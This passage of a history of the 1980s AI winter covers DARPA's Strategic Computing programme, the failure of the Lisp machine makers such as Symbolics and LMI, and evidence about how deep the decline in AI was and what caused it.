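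American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). William Norris, chairman of Control Data, called the founding meeting early in 1982, and 19 companies had joined by the time MCC opened in September 1983. Members worked together on research they would otherwise have duplicated, and those that paid for a programme had exclusive use of its patents for three years. In 1984 Congress limited the damages such ventures could face under antitrust law.

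Cyc, Lenat's common-sense project, began at MCC. Accounts often put its cost at $200 million, which matches Lenat's estimate of 2,000 person-years at $100,000 each, the rough rate used above for Digital's maintenance staff. The figure is plausible for the project's whole life, which continued for decades after it left MCC, but not for its years there, because MCC's members invested about $300 million in all of the consortium's research over its first eight years, and Cyc was one of many projects.

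### The plan for Strategic Computing

Kahn wanted money for basic research on chips, computer design and AI, all of which he thought were ready for rapid progress. Cooper believed that Congress would pay only for recognisable military products with deadlines. Kahn objected that asking for specific applications was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they would find. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly recruited from Xerox, rewrite the plan around three applications, one for each of the main armed services. In December, President Reagan signed the law that funded it.

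Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid in which each layer would supply the one above:

| Layer, from the top | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Military applications | A driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, a battle management system for the navy |
| AI | Vision, speech, natural language, expert systems |
| Computer architecture | Machines with many processors working at once |
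| Microelectronics | Faster chips, some able to survive the effects of a nuclear explosion |
| Infrastructure | Networks, research computers, a service for making experimental chips |

Conway's team wanted a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. They estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing systems had around 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The navy's system would need 20,000 rules, more than three times as many as XCON had in 1987.

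DARPA started work on the applications at the same time as the research they depended on. It had admitted in a draft of the plan that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody could schedule. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, reviewed the programme for a Defense Department panel in 1984 and wrote that it "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able".

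### The autonomous land vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the autonomous land vehicle. The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with a video camera at the front and racks of computers inside.

The first version could only follow a road. One program searched each camera image for the road's edges and calculated points along its centre. Another compared these points with those from earlier images and, if they were consistent, plotted a path. A third program steered. If the vision program failed, the second could use stored data about the road instead. Martin's engineers compared this process to the work of the spinal cord and brainstem.

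In May 1985 the vehicle covered about a kilometre in just under 18 minutes, roughly walking pace. Roads then proved much harder to detect than expected. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac confused the vision program, as did shadows, repair patches and dirt tracked onto the road. One method worked only on flat ground, and another coped with hills but not curves. A third handled hills and curves but was too slow on the vehicle's computers.

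DARPA kept adding public demonstrations, so Martin's staff spent their time preparing for the next one and avoided untested software that might embarrass them. University researchers were supposed to test their ideas on the vehicle but could rarely get access to it, and those at Carnegie Mellon converted a Chevrolet van into their own. Cooper had expected the applications to pull the research forward, but the vehicle project mostly pushed Martin towards methods that would pass the next test.

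The vehicle passed its November 1987 demonstration, reaching 20 kilometres an hour and steering around plastic dustbins. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the programme, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called it "too much demo-driven". Development stopped after more than $13 million had gone into the first phase, and DARPA cancelled the rest of the project in April 1988. The army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was large, slow and white.

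### A general expert system

DARPA's most ambitious AI goal was an expert system shell general enough for any military application. The agency contracted Teknowledge to develop it for about $1.8 million over two years, and IntelliCorp for almost $1.3 million. IntelliCorp received another contract for $2.8 million, and in 1986 the programme's manager asked for a further $5.4 million for Teknowledge.

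IntelliCorp agreed to build a tool that combined nearly every feature researchers had tried in expert systems. It was to reason about several hypothetical situations at once, explain its conclusions, plan its own work and keep its knowledge base consistent as the facts changed. Nobody had put all of these features into one program before. IntelliCorp added some of them to its commercial shell, KEE. After Richard Fikes, who led the work, left in October 1987, the remaining researchers each worked on their own part, and the parts did not fit together.

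Teknowledge designed its tool ABE to let programs written separately and in different languages work together. It was late and fell short of what the company had promised. Teknowledge had written ABE in Lisp, but General Motors, one of its main corporate investors, wanted its expert systems in C. DARPA would not pay for the conversion, so Teknowledge did. Navy planners used ABE for a prototype, but the company could not sell ABE.

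Both companies had difficulty because expert systems rely on many assumptions about a particular problem, and a general-purpose tool can make only a few. The teams building the military applications ended up writing their own expert systems, each for one job.

### The parts that worked

FRESH, the most useful expert system to come out of Strategic Computing, did a single job that the Pacific Fleet wanted done. It kept track of how ready the fleet's ships were and helped to reassign them. DARPA installed it next to the fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where officers tested each version on real data and told the developers what to change. By 1987 FRESH did in 90 minutes what had taken staff 15 hours. The army had no comparable part in developing the programme's autonomous land vehicle.

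Speech recognition did better than planned and was one of the most successful parts of the AI programme. The target was a system that could understand continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and researchers had such systems running by the end of the programme. They did this partly by relying less on hand-written rules and more on statistics from examples. Their programs used recorded speech to estimate how likely each sound was to match a given signal, and how likely one word was to follow another. The estimates for word sequences helped the system tell "right" from "write" after the word "turn", for example.

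### Spending and the cuts of 1986

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, on top of its ordinary computing budget. For the first few years, the money fell well short of the plan:

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Actual funding | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million | Some chip research moved to the missile defence programme |
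| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million | Deficit cuts, and $12 million that Congress reserved for a university centre |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million | DARPA's leaders preferred other projects |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million | Partial recovery; the programme's highest year |

The 1986 cut had little to do with AI's results. Congress had passed a law to reduce the federal deficit, and Reagan exempted military pay and missile defence, so everything else in the defence budget lost more. The budget for computer architecture fell the most, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. The AI portion fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. Until then, Strategic Computing's managers had protected AI better than hardware.

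### Jack Schwartz

In the autumn of 1987, Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He had already expressed scepticism about AI in an encyclopedia article that year, arguing that the field had yet to find "any unifying principles of self organization" and that its applications were separate pieces of ingenuity, not products of a general technology. He thought that expert systems worked because their builders narrowed the problem and programmed it cleverly, and that progress might therefore require many specialised systems.

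If Schwartz was right, paying companies to build a general expert system was a mistake, and the experience of Teknowledge and IntelliCorp supports him. His predecessor, Saul Amarel, had reached a similar view of general tools, saying "There's no single universal mechanism for problem solving", but had responded by steering researchers towards systems for particular kinds of task. Schwartz's argument was no reason to stop that work, and it fitted speech recognition poorly, since general statistical methods were making rapid progress there.

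On his first trip to the west coast, Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while the head of each project stood at the other and had up to fifteen minutes to justify its funding. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque" and thought Schwartz had come to kill the projects. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, remembered him arriving with "his knife out". Both men stood to lose money, but their accounts are consistent with what Schwartz did. He did not cancel their contracts at once, but he told both companies not to expect full funding to finish the work, or any new money for their tools afterwards.

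Conrad Bock, a programmer at IntelliCorp, objected that American sponsors wanted quick results while the Japanese made long commitments to research. The Fifth Generation is weak evidence for this view, since Japan kept its commitment for 11 years and did not get the machines it wanted either. A better objection is that DARPA gave two small companies only a few years to do something no one had done before, and then judged the whole approach by their failure.

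The best-known figures for Schwartz's cuts come from secondary accounts. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, puts DARPA's spending on expert systems at $3.6 million, rising to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988 and falling to $3 million in 1989–90. The $5.2 million figure is plausible, as the second Teknowledge contract alone would have cost about $2.7 million a year. But such a cut would have been small beside the 1986 reductions. It mattered because DARPA provided most federal funding for AI, according to the National Research Council, and a sceptic now ran the office that spent much of it.

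### High-performance computing and DART

Strategic Computing's budget peaked in 1988, Schwartz's first full year, so the programme did not collapse when he arrived, but its priorities had already begun to change. During the 1986 cuts, Stephen Squires, who managed computer architecture, cut funding for prototypes of parallel machines by less than 4 percent and for the rest of his programme, including software and programming tools, by 86 percent. He later became acting head of the computing office. After 1988, DARPA moved a large part of the money into a separate programme for high-performance computing. Its managers replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges".

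Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised", though it produced some remarkable technology. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that the time was not ripe for many of the programme's goals. The later history of driverless vehicles fits this explanation. Carnegie Mellon continued its work after the Martin project ended, and one of its later vehicles reached 62 miles an hour on the highway.

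People who think the money was well spent usually point to DART, a planning system that DARPA helped develop around 1990. American forces used it to schedule troop and supply movements for the Gulf War. Planners could change one part of a schedule and see the effects on the rest within hours, where older methods took weeks. DARPA has claimed that DART alone repaid everything the agency had spent on AI over the previous 30 years.

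The claim is hard to check because it depends on an estimate of what the same operation would have cost without DART, and because DARPA was judging its own spending. DART was useful even if the claim is exaggerated. Like FRESH, it did one well-defined job for military staff who needed it, but it was not the general reasoning machine that Kahn and Cooper had described to Congress.

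## The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Many of Strategic Computing's researchers used Lisp machines, and so did the AI groups of large companies. Four manufacturers supplied most of the machines, and their combined sales peaked in 1986. LMI failed in spring 1987, Xerox and Texas Instruments (TI) left the market over the following four years, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

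### The market in 1986

Phillips took the most useful estimate of the market's size from a trade magazine of August 1986. It put the year's sales of dedicated Lisp machines at $200 million and gave each maker's share, from which the dollar amounts here follow:

| Maker | Share in 1986 | Implied sales | How it left the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | $116 million | Filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993 |
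| LMI | 13% | $26 million | Filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | $24 million | Discontinued the Explorer early in 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | $18 million | Moved the business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and closed it in 1989 |
| Others | 8% | $16 million | |

The dates in the table show that the Lisp machine market took more than a year to collapse, though popular histories often describe an industry worth half a billion dollars that vanished in a single year. The smaller estimate of the industry's size also has better support, because it agrees with Symbolics's own results. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 paper by four MIT students (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues), gives the company's revenue for fiscal 1986 as $114.2 million, very close to the $116 million that a 58 percent share implies. The match may be partly luck, since the magazine made its estimate partway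 through the year. But if the market had been worth $500 million, Symbolics's competitors would have sold nearly $400 million of Lisp machines, and LMI's sales in 1984 were only $10 million.

Half a billion dollars is more plausible as the value of all the Lisp machines ever sold. About 7,000 existed by 1988, and at a guessed average price of $70,000 each, the total would be $490 million. The half-billion figure may also include expert system software.

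Phillips puts the Lisp machine market at $85 million in 1985, so it more than doubled in a year. Manufacturers were planning offices, factories and staff with almost no experience of what demand would be once most laboratories had their first machine.

### How the four makers left

LMI was already weak at the market's peak. It had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983, each built by hand, and had not made a profit since 1980. TI bought a quarter of the company in 1983, grew tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, and licensed its design to make a competing machine, the Explorer. TI then won an order for 400 machines from MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, at prices that neither LMI nor Symbolics could match.

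In November 1985 LMI raised another $18.1 million, bringing the total invested in it to $40 million. The following summer, the team behind its expert system for controlling industrial processes left to found Gensym. LMI filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. Gensym sold software for ordinary computers and went public in 1996.

Symbolics took much longer to fail, because it had many more customers who needed support. Its revenue, in millions of dollars, changed like this:

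| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales fell by 45 percent in two years. Training and consulting doubled, but this made up for less than a third of the loss. The company had grown to more than 1,000 employees, and in 1986 it had signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles. It turned out not to need the offices and had trouble subletting them.

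The board had hired Brian Sear, an executive from another electronics company, to control costs. Sear wanted to sell Symbolics's software separately from its hardware, as part of a broad marketing strategy like that of Sun Microsystems, the leading workstation maker. Russell Noftsker, the chairman, wanted to keep building the most powerful Lisp machines, and the research staff supported him. Both men left in January 1988. According to Graylin and colleagues, the board forced them out, but Phillips writes that they took the dispute to the board and decided to resign.

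The next chief executive, Jay Wurts, cut the staff to 450. Symbolics began selling its Lisp processor on circuit boards that customers could plug into a Macintosh or a Sun. Phillips writes that the company then returned to profit, but the recovery did not last. In 1991 the board brought in another chief executive, who sold parts of the business and had some of the Lisp products rewritten in C++, a popular language for commercial software.

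TI and Xerox could afford to lose money on Lisp machines, and each stopped making them when the business was no longer worth continuing. TI's largest known Lisp machine contract, with the computer company Sperry, was worth $42 million over three years from 1985. That averages $14 million a year, more than half of TI's implied Lisp machine sales in 1986, so its Explorer machine depended heavily on one customer. When TI discontinued the Explorer, a marketing manager said that the industry "did not embrace LISP-based engines".

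Xerox had the cheapest machines. In 1985 it introduced two models at $9,995 and $15,865, while competitors charged several times as much. Larry Masinter, who had worked on Xerox's Lisp software, described the end of the business in a 2025 discussion in the online group Medley Interlisp core. He recalled that money for special AI hardware and software ran out as people found other ways to solve their problems, and that Lisp was too small a business to matter much to Xerox. He remembered no single disaster.

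### Why stock hardware caught up

According to Phillips, Symbolics cut the price of its machine from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987, or about 19 percent a year. The $40,000 must have been near the bottom of the range, because Graylin and colleagues give 1988 prices from $36,000 to $125,000. A Sun that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 that year. Plenty of memory and a commercial Lisp compiler would have added to that, so the real gap was probably smaller. Thomas Knight, one of Symbolics's founders, thought the company's machine was much better than a Sun but about twice the price.

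Sun also had the advantage of volume, which Moon had acknowledged in ordinary processors. It bought its chips from Motorola, which sold them to many other companies, while Symbolics had to recover the cost of its processors from a few thousand machines. Motorola could therefore afford to improve its chips faster.

A made-up example shows how quickly this can remove a lead. Suppose that a Lisp machine starts out running Lisp programs three times as fast as a stock machine. Suppose also that special hardware gets 25 percent faster each year and stock hardware 60 percent. The table gives speeds relative to the stock machine at the start:

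| Year | Lisp machine | Stock machine | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 0.9 times |

The lead shrinks each year by a factor of 1.60 ÷ 1.25, or 1.28. It therefore lasts log(lead) ÷ log(1.28) years, or about four and a half years for a threefold lead. Because of the logarithm, duration does not grow in proportion to the lead, and a tenfold lead would be gone in just over nine years. A lead of 1.3, roughly what the Stanford instruction counts implied for checking tags in hardware, would last about one year.

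The cheapest Symbolics machine in 1988 cost about 2.6 times as much as the cheapest suitable Sun. Even if it were three times as fast, it would offer only about 1.15 times as much speed for the money, and in the example this advantage disappears in seven months.

Delays also reduce a specialized processor's lead over stock hardware. Symbolics delivered Ivory, the single-chip processor it put on its plug-in boards, about two years late. In the example, stock hardware becomes 2.56 times as fast in two years, so a design meant to be three times as fast as stock hardware would be less than 1.2 times as fast if it came out two years late without any changes.

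The rates in this example are invented, and real ones varied from chip to chip, but the direction is clear. Phillips reported that by 1999, Digital's general-purpose Alpha processor could emulate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as Symbolics's own fastest chips. Emulation usually takes several instructions for each one emulated, so the Alpha must have been many times faster than those chips.

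### Compilers and applications

Better compilers also narrowed the gap. Richard Gabriel, who had run the Stanford benchmarks, founded Lucid in 1984 to sell Lisp for stock hardware. Weinreb of Symbolics thought such systems were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". But the programmer Paul Graham, who used both kinds, said that Lucid's Lisp on a Sun was as fast as Symbolics's own, in a comment reproduced in lemonodor's blog post *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007).

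Lucid, which sold Lisp for stock hardware, nevertheless failed in 1994. This does not clearly show that Lisp machines lost for reasons besides the lower price of stock hardware, because by most accounts Lucid's Lisp business was still making money and the company failed because of an expensive attempt to sell a programming environment for C++. Its managers had moved into C++ because they expected the Lisp market to stay small. Harlequin, a British software company, bought the Lisp product and was still selling Lisp tools in 1999.

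Weinreb explains the small market by distinguishing customers who bought a Lisp machine to write programs from those who would have bought one to run a program someone else had written. The number of Lisp programmers was limited, so Symbolics needed customers of the second kind, and "VARs and OEMs", meaning companies that would build its machines into their own products, was "practically a mantra" there. Only one company, ICAD, which sold engineering design software, ever made a major application that ran solely on Symbolics machines.

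Other software companies had good reasons to avoid Lisp machines. Their customers wanted to spread the cost of a computer over several uses, and a Sun could run a growing number of programs for Unix, an operating system that many manufacturers supported. A Unix program written for one maker's workstation could run on another's with modest changes. Symbolics had to write nearly all the software for its own machines, and a customer who bought one for ICAD could use it for little else.

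Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI Laboratory, told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics was "doomed" from the beginning because it ignored the market for running finished AI programs. The company did work with Intel on software that would have let customers run Lisp programs on a cheap 386 processor, but its board cancelled the project in the mid-1980s to save money, after the company had missed other deadlines.

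### DARPA's purchases

DARPA went through the same change as a customer. When Strategic Computing began, its AI researchers were sharing computers too small for their programs, and the agency planned to give them Lisp machines. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the purchases, had the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California buy the machines. According to Roland and Shiman, ISI tested what was available. LMI's machine was a hand-wired prototype running at half speed with a memory cache that did not work, and TI's was far from production. In March 1984 DARPA therefore approved the purchase of 30 Symbolics 3600s for $2.76 million, or about $92,000 each.

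By the end of 1985 DARPA had spent more than $8 million on about 100 Lisp machines, of which Symbolics supplied 83, TI ten, Xerox five and LMI one. Symbolics was selling about $100 million of products a year, so direct purchases by DARPA were a small part of its business. DARPA's research grants mattered more. Weinreb says that many of the universities and laboratories that bought Symbolics machines paid for them with DARPA money. Graylin and colleagues credit the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, but Weinreb doubts that it paid for many machines and thinks their argument works if "Star Wars" is replaced with "DARPA".

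DARPA also made it easier for its researchers to leave Lisp machines. Several laboratories had their own dialects of Lisp, and a program written in one often needed changes before it would run in another. In 1984 researchers and manufacturers agreed on a standard, Common Lisp, and DARPA required every machine it bought to support the standard so that laboratories could share their work. Once Sun workstations had Common Lisp, researchers could also move a program from a $92,000 machine to a much cheaper one.

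DARPA let researchers choose their machines, and by 1986 many were choosing Suns. ISI bought 23 that February and had a total of 45 on order by June. The Suns of early 1986 were almost certainly from the Sun-3 series, which used Motorola's 68020. In Moon's benchmarks that chip, at full speed, had come fairly close to a Symbolics 3640. Roland and Shiman call these Suns "Sparc" workstations, but Sun did not introduce a computer with its SPARC processor until 1987.

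Roland and Shiman also write that the purchases had shifted almost entirely to workstations by early 1986, but ISI's records show a slower change. USC Information Sciences Institute's *1987 Annual Technical Report* (1990), which covers July 1986 to November 1987, lists 75 major machines bought for Strategic Computing in a year. Of these, 30 were from Symbolics, ten were TI Explorers and 35 were Suns, so more than half were still Lisp machines. The report explains that general-purpose computers, once good enough only for tasks like editing, could now handle most of the demanding work too.

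The change was complete by the end of the decade. USC Information Sciences Institute's *A Research Program in Computer Technology* (1990), the final report on the same contract, lists 85 machines bought in the contract's last year, which ended in November 1989: 40 Suns, 20 Apples, 15 PCs and 10 NeXT computers.

It is debatable whether the early purchases were a mistake. Roland and Shiman think the AI researchers were out of touch with hardware developments and that DARPA followed them "blindly down a dead end". Ohlander defended the agency by saying that it bought what people asked for. In an account of the programme, Good Science Project points out that DARPA was paying for faster chips at the same time, so its managers had reason to expect the machines to become obsolete. It suggests that they could have waited about three years.

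Waiting would also have had a drawback, because no workstation in 1984 could do the work. The machines stayed in use longer than "dead end" suggests. At the end of 1989, ISI's own computer centre still supported 18 Symbolics machines and 17 Explorers, alongside 58 Suns. The reasonable alternative for DARPA was to buy fewer at a time.

### What insiders blamed

Symbolics's former employees and customers mostly agree that cheap workstations beat it. They disagree about how much the company contributed to its own defeat.

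Weinreb blamed what he called "dogma". People at Symbolics went on believing in special hardware after it had lost most of its value, and they thought anyone who questioned it didn't understand. They scorned companies that wrote expert systems in C. As late as July 1991, after TI had dropped the Explorer, Withington, who worked at Symbolics, wrote that rumours of the Lisp machine's death were "greatly exaggerated". Weinreb also criticised Symbolics for never advertising its excellent tools for programming in Fortran, C and Ada, which might have attracted customers with no interest in Lisp.

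Graham, by contrast, said he stopped using Lisp machines because they were needlessly complicated. Equal speed on a Sun would not have been enough to make him switch. The Lisp machines' manuals filled a whole shelf, and the programmers had written each part of the software as if it had to have every possible feature. Nobody at the company had the authority, or the taste, to tell them to stop.

Graylin and colleagues trace the same habit to the company's origins in a laboratory. The founders had designed the first Lisp machines for themselves, and they kept treating themselves as typical users. Moon told Graylin and colleagues by email that changes in the market had little effect on technical details. He also regretted the time Symbolics had spent on its own displays, laser printers and networks, which other companies did better and more cheaply a few years later. Employees disagreed about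 the company's purpose. Its 1985 annual report said the goal was leadership in computers for AI, but Noftsker later insisted that "we were never an AI company".

Knight mainly blamed management, which he described as never better than mediocre. Phillips gives an example from 1984, when Symbolics started selling its next model, the 3670, before it was ready, and customers stopped ordering the 3600 while they waited. Noftsker then shipped non-working 3670s so the company could record the sales, and had them repaired afterwards. But Knight added that Symbolics would probably have struggled even with better managers.

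After more than twenty interviews, Phillips concluded that the founders of the AI industry as a whole were inexperienced managers with academic habits who misunderstood their customers and let the press and the public expect too much. The thesis is strong on software companies, where much depended on whether a firm sold tools or consulting. It is less convincing on hardware, because the makers of Lisp machines were very different kinds of company and all failed in that market. TI was an experienced manufacturer that could sell cheaply and absorb losses, and Xerox had low prices from 1985. Neither had Symbolics's leases or its quarrels, but both left the market before Symbolics did.

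Makers of other specialized computers also did badly. Thinking Machines and Kendall Square Research, which built massively parallel computers, both filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Making general-purpose computers did not guarantee success either. Apollo, Sun's main early competitor in workstations, had lost its independence by 1989, and Weinreb complained that critics of Symbolics never asked why. Bad management probably increased Symbolics's losses and hastened its bankruptcy, but even a well-run maker of Lisp machines would have faced stock hardware that improved faster than its own.

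Symbolics' best missed chance was probably to sell its software for other manufacturers' computers, as Sear had wanted. Graylin and colleagues report that during the critical years many potential customers wanted only the software but could not buy it without an expensive machine. Symbolics did not switch completely to software until 1993. Lucid's experience suggests that an earlier switch could have supported a small company, but not the 1,000 employees and the offices that Symbolics had taken on by 1986.

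## How deep the winter was and what caused it

An AI winter requires funding and interest to fall across the field. The failure of the Lisp machine makers would not amount to one by itself, since they sold about $200 million of hardware in their best year. Counts of members and book mentions rose in the 1970s, but most of the comparable counts fell after 1986.

### Measuring the decline

Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that mentions of "artificial intelligence" in a collection of digitised books grew steadily in the 1970s, shot up in the 1980s and fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at their peak, and still falling. In the late 1980s "expert systems" was as common a phrase as "artificial intelligence", but its use then fell faster.

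AAAI's 1986 conference drew about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after that year. It reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. However, part of the 1986 crowd had come for the trade show. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, remembers that the expert systems boom raised attendance for several years and earned the society a substantial income. Buyers and sellers were probably the first to stop coming, so the fall in attendance overstates the loss of researchers.

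Haigh also points to the Turing Award. Feigenbaum shared it in 1994 with Raj Reddy, who led speech research at Carnegie Mellon, and then sixteen selection committees in a row chose nobody from AI. The gap ended in 2011 with Judea Pearl, who had rebuilt reasoning programs on probability theory. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committees had also chosen nobody from AI in the eighteen years between Newell and Simon's award in 1975 and the 1994 award, through the growth of the 1970s and the boom of the 1980s. Awards also come long after the work. Pearl, for example, published his main book on the subject in 1988.

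Senator counted words in the titles of papers at Innovative Applications of AI, a conference that began in 1989 and at first accepted only systems already in use:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

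The number of papers nearly halved by 1993 and then levelled off. The share of titles containing the word "expert" changed little, from 24 percent in the first four years to 22 percent in the last four, and the yearly numbers are too small and erratic to show a trend. By contrast, expert systems disappeared from the titles at AAAI's main research conference during these years. Researchers dropped the subject while some companies were still using such systems.

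Funding is the hardest of these to measure. Haigh writes that investors stopped backing AI start-ups and that research grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs, but he gives no totals. Concern about the field lasted well into the 1990s. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls "continuing concern about an AI 'winter'" between 1993 and 1995, when AAAI was trying to agree on a new direction for the field.

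These measures all show a decline beginning in the late 1980s, but they differ on when it ended. Attendance began to recover after 1999, while book mentions were still falling in 2010. Haigh calls the whole period a "two-decade slump", which describes the reputation of the term "artificial intelligence" better than it describes the research.

### What kept going

Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. AI's place in the curriculum even improved. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, had offered it as an advanced elective. The 1991 version made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover, with nine hours of lectures, the same as databases. Committees had planned this change during the boom, so its timing partly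 reflects a delay, but universities kept the courses.

The decline was also less international than most histories imply. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Histories in English have treated AI as an almost entirely American and British project, so there may be other exceptions.

Some work continued under new names. In the 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules to a business process were called "expert systems". In the 1990s, companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic", and rules of this kind became central to network security. Senator lists some of the terms researchers used in proposals to avoid writing "AI", including "machine intelligence", "decision support" and "optimization".

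Other research had never been called AI. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM relied on statistics, and IBM did not regard its work as AI. Neural network researchers usually called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Their main conference, which began in 1987, had far outgrown AAAI's by the 2010s. Counting mentions of AI in books therefore overstates the decline, because it leaves out both the renamed rule-based programs and the research that would later revive the field.

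### McDermott's worst case, item by item

In 1984 Drew McDermott had asked his audience to imagine a disaster five years ahead. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it "was taking place just as described". The record is more mixed:

| McDermott's scenario | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles fail to roll | The vehicle rolled, slowly, but DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987 and cancelled what was left of the project the next April. The programme continued until 1993 with other priorities | Partly right |
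| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government gets out of computing | No market for logic machines appeared, but the government paid for the full project and then began another | Half right |
| Every start-up fails | LMI, Symbolics and Lucid failed. Gensym and the Carnegie Group went public in the mid-1990s | Wrong |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies lose interest | TI dropped the Explorer in 1991. A year earlier it had joined Digital, Ford and US West in a project to develop new expert system software | Partly right |
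| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became scarcer, but DARPA still paid for speech recognition and for the planning system DART | Exaggerated |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did | Right |

McDermott was right that the full scenario was unlikely. Ohlander's forecast of a shakeout was closer to what happened commercially, but he was too confident about government funding.

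### Five explanations

Participants and historians have blamed the winter on five things:

- Stock hardware overtook the Lisp machines.
- Expert systems cost too much to maintain.
- The technology could not do what its promoters had promised.
- Government money moved elsewhere.
- The companies were badly run.

All five happened, so evidence for one of them does little to show what caused the winter. It is more useful to look for cases where only one of the causes was present.

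The makers of Lisp machines failed because of cheap workstations, as did the makers of other specialised computers. In the comment reproduced by lemonodor, Graham agreed with Weinreb that Symbolics fell in a general defeat of custom hardware, along with the parallel computer companies. Two of those companies, Thinking Machines and Kendall Square, failed in 1994. Kendall Square had no particular connection with Lisp. Thinking Machines is a weaker comparison because its founders had AI in mind and its early customers could program in a version of Lisp, but by the 1990s it sold mostly to scientists who used other languages.

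Hardware does not explain the rest of the winter, because something else was holding down demand for expert system software. The companies that sold it struggled while computers were getting better and cheaper, which should have helped them, since customers no longer needed a $92,000 machine to run it.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in tables and let people retrieve it with a general query language instead of writing a program for each search. Like expert systems, relational databases began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, start-ups with university connections sold the software, and the field's leaders won Turing Awards. Relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses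 in the world.

Haigh's explanation is that most companies could not build up the skills that expert systems required. Senator blames the empty shells. Databases are also empty when customers buy them, but they are easier to fill. Clerks can enter orders and addresses as part of their ordinary work, and companies already had this information on paper or in older systems. To fill a shell, someone had to interview experts who could not easily say what they knew.

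Adding to an expert system can also be harder than adding to a database, because a new rule can change which other rules apply, and in what order. Each addition may therefore require checks on the rest. Digital's staff found XCON harder to change as it grew, even after years of practice. A bank with ten times as many customers needs a bigger database, but a new customer's address does not alter anyone else's, so its staff do not have to understand all the records at once.

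Phillips quotes the marketing writer Geoffrey Moore, who blamed AI's failure to reach ordinary customers on a lack of mainstream hardware, easy integration with existing systems, an established design method and trained people. By the early 1990s suppliers had largely solved the hardware problem. The lack of an established design method and trained people was much harder to fix, because it came from the difficulty of writing rules.

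According to Phillips, forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but revenue averaged around $400 million. The forecasts were five to thirty times too high. Phillips warns that reputable magazines published very different figures for the same year, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

The sellers knew they were exaggerating. In a keynote talk, *AI: Winter of Our Discontent*, Gabriel (2024) recalls working with a co-founder of Lucid on "the most outrageous predictions of market sizes that didn't revolt us as scientists", because investors expected them. Customers heard that expert systems could replace specialists who were about to retire. Even a program that worked could disappoint them. Senator points out that a medical diagnosis system does little for a doctor's productivity, because diagnosis is a small part of the job.

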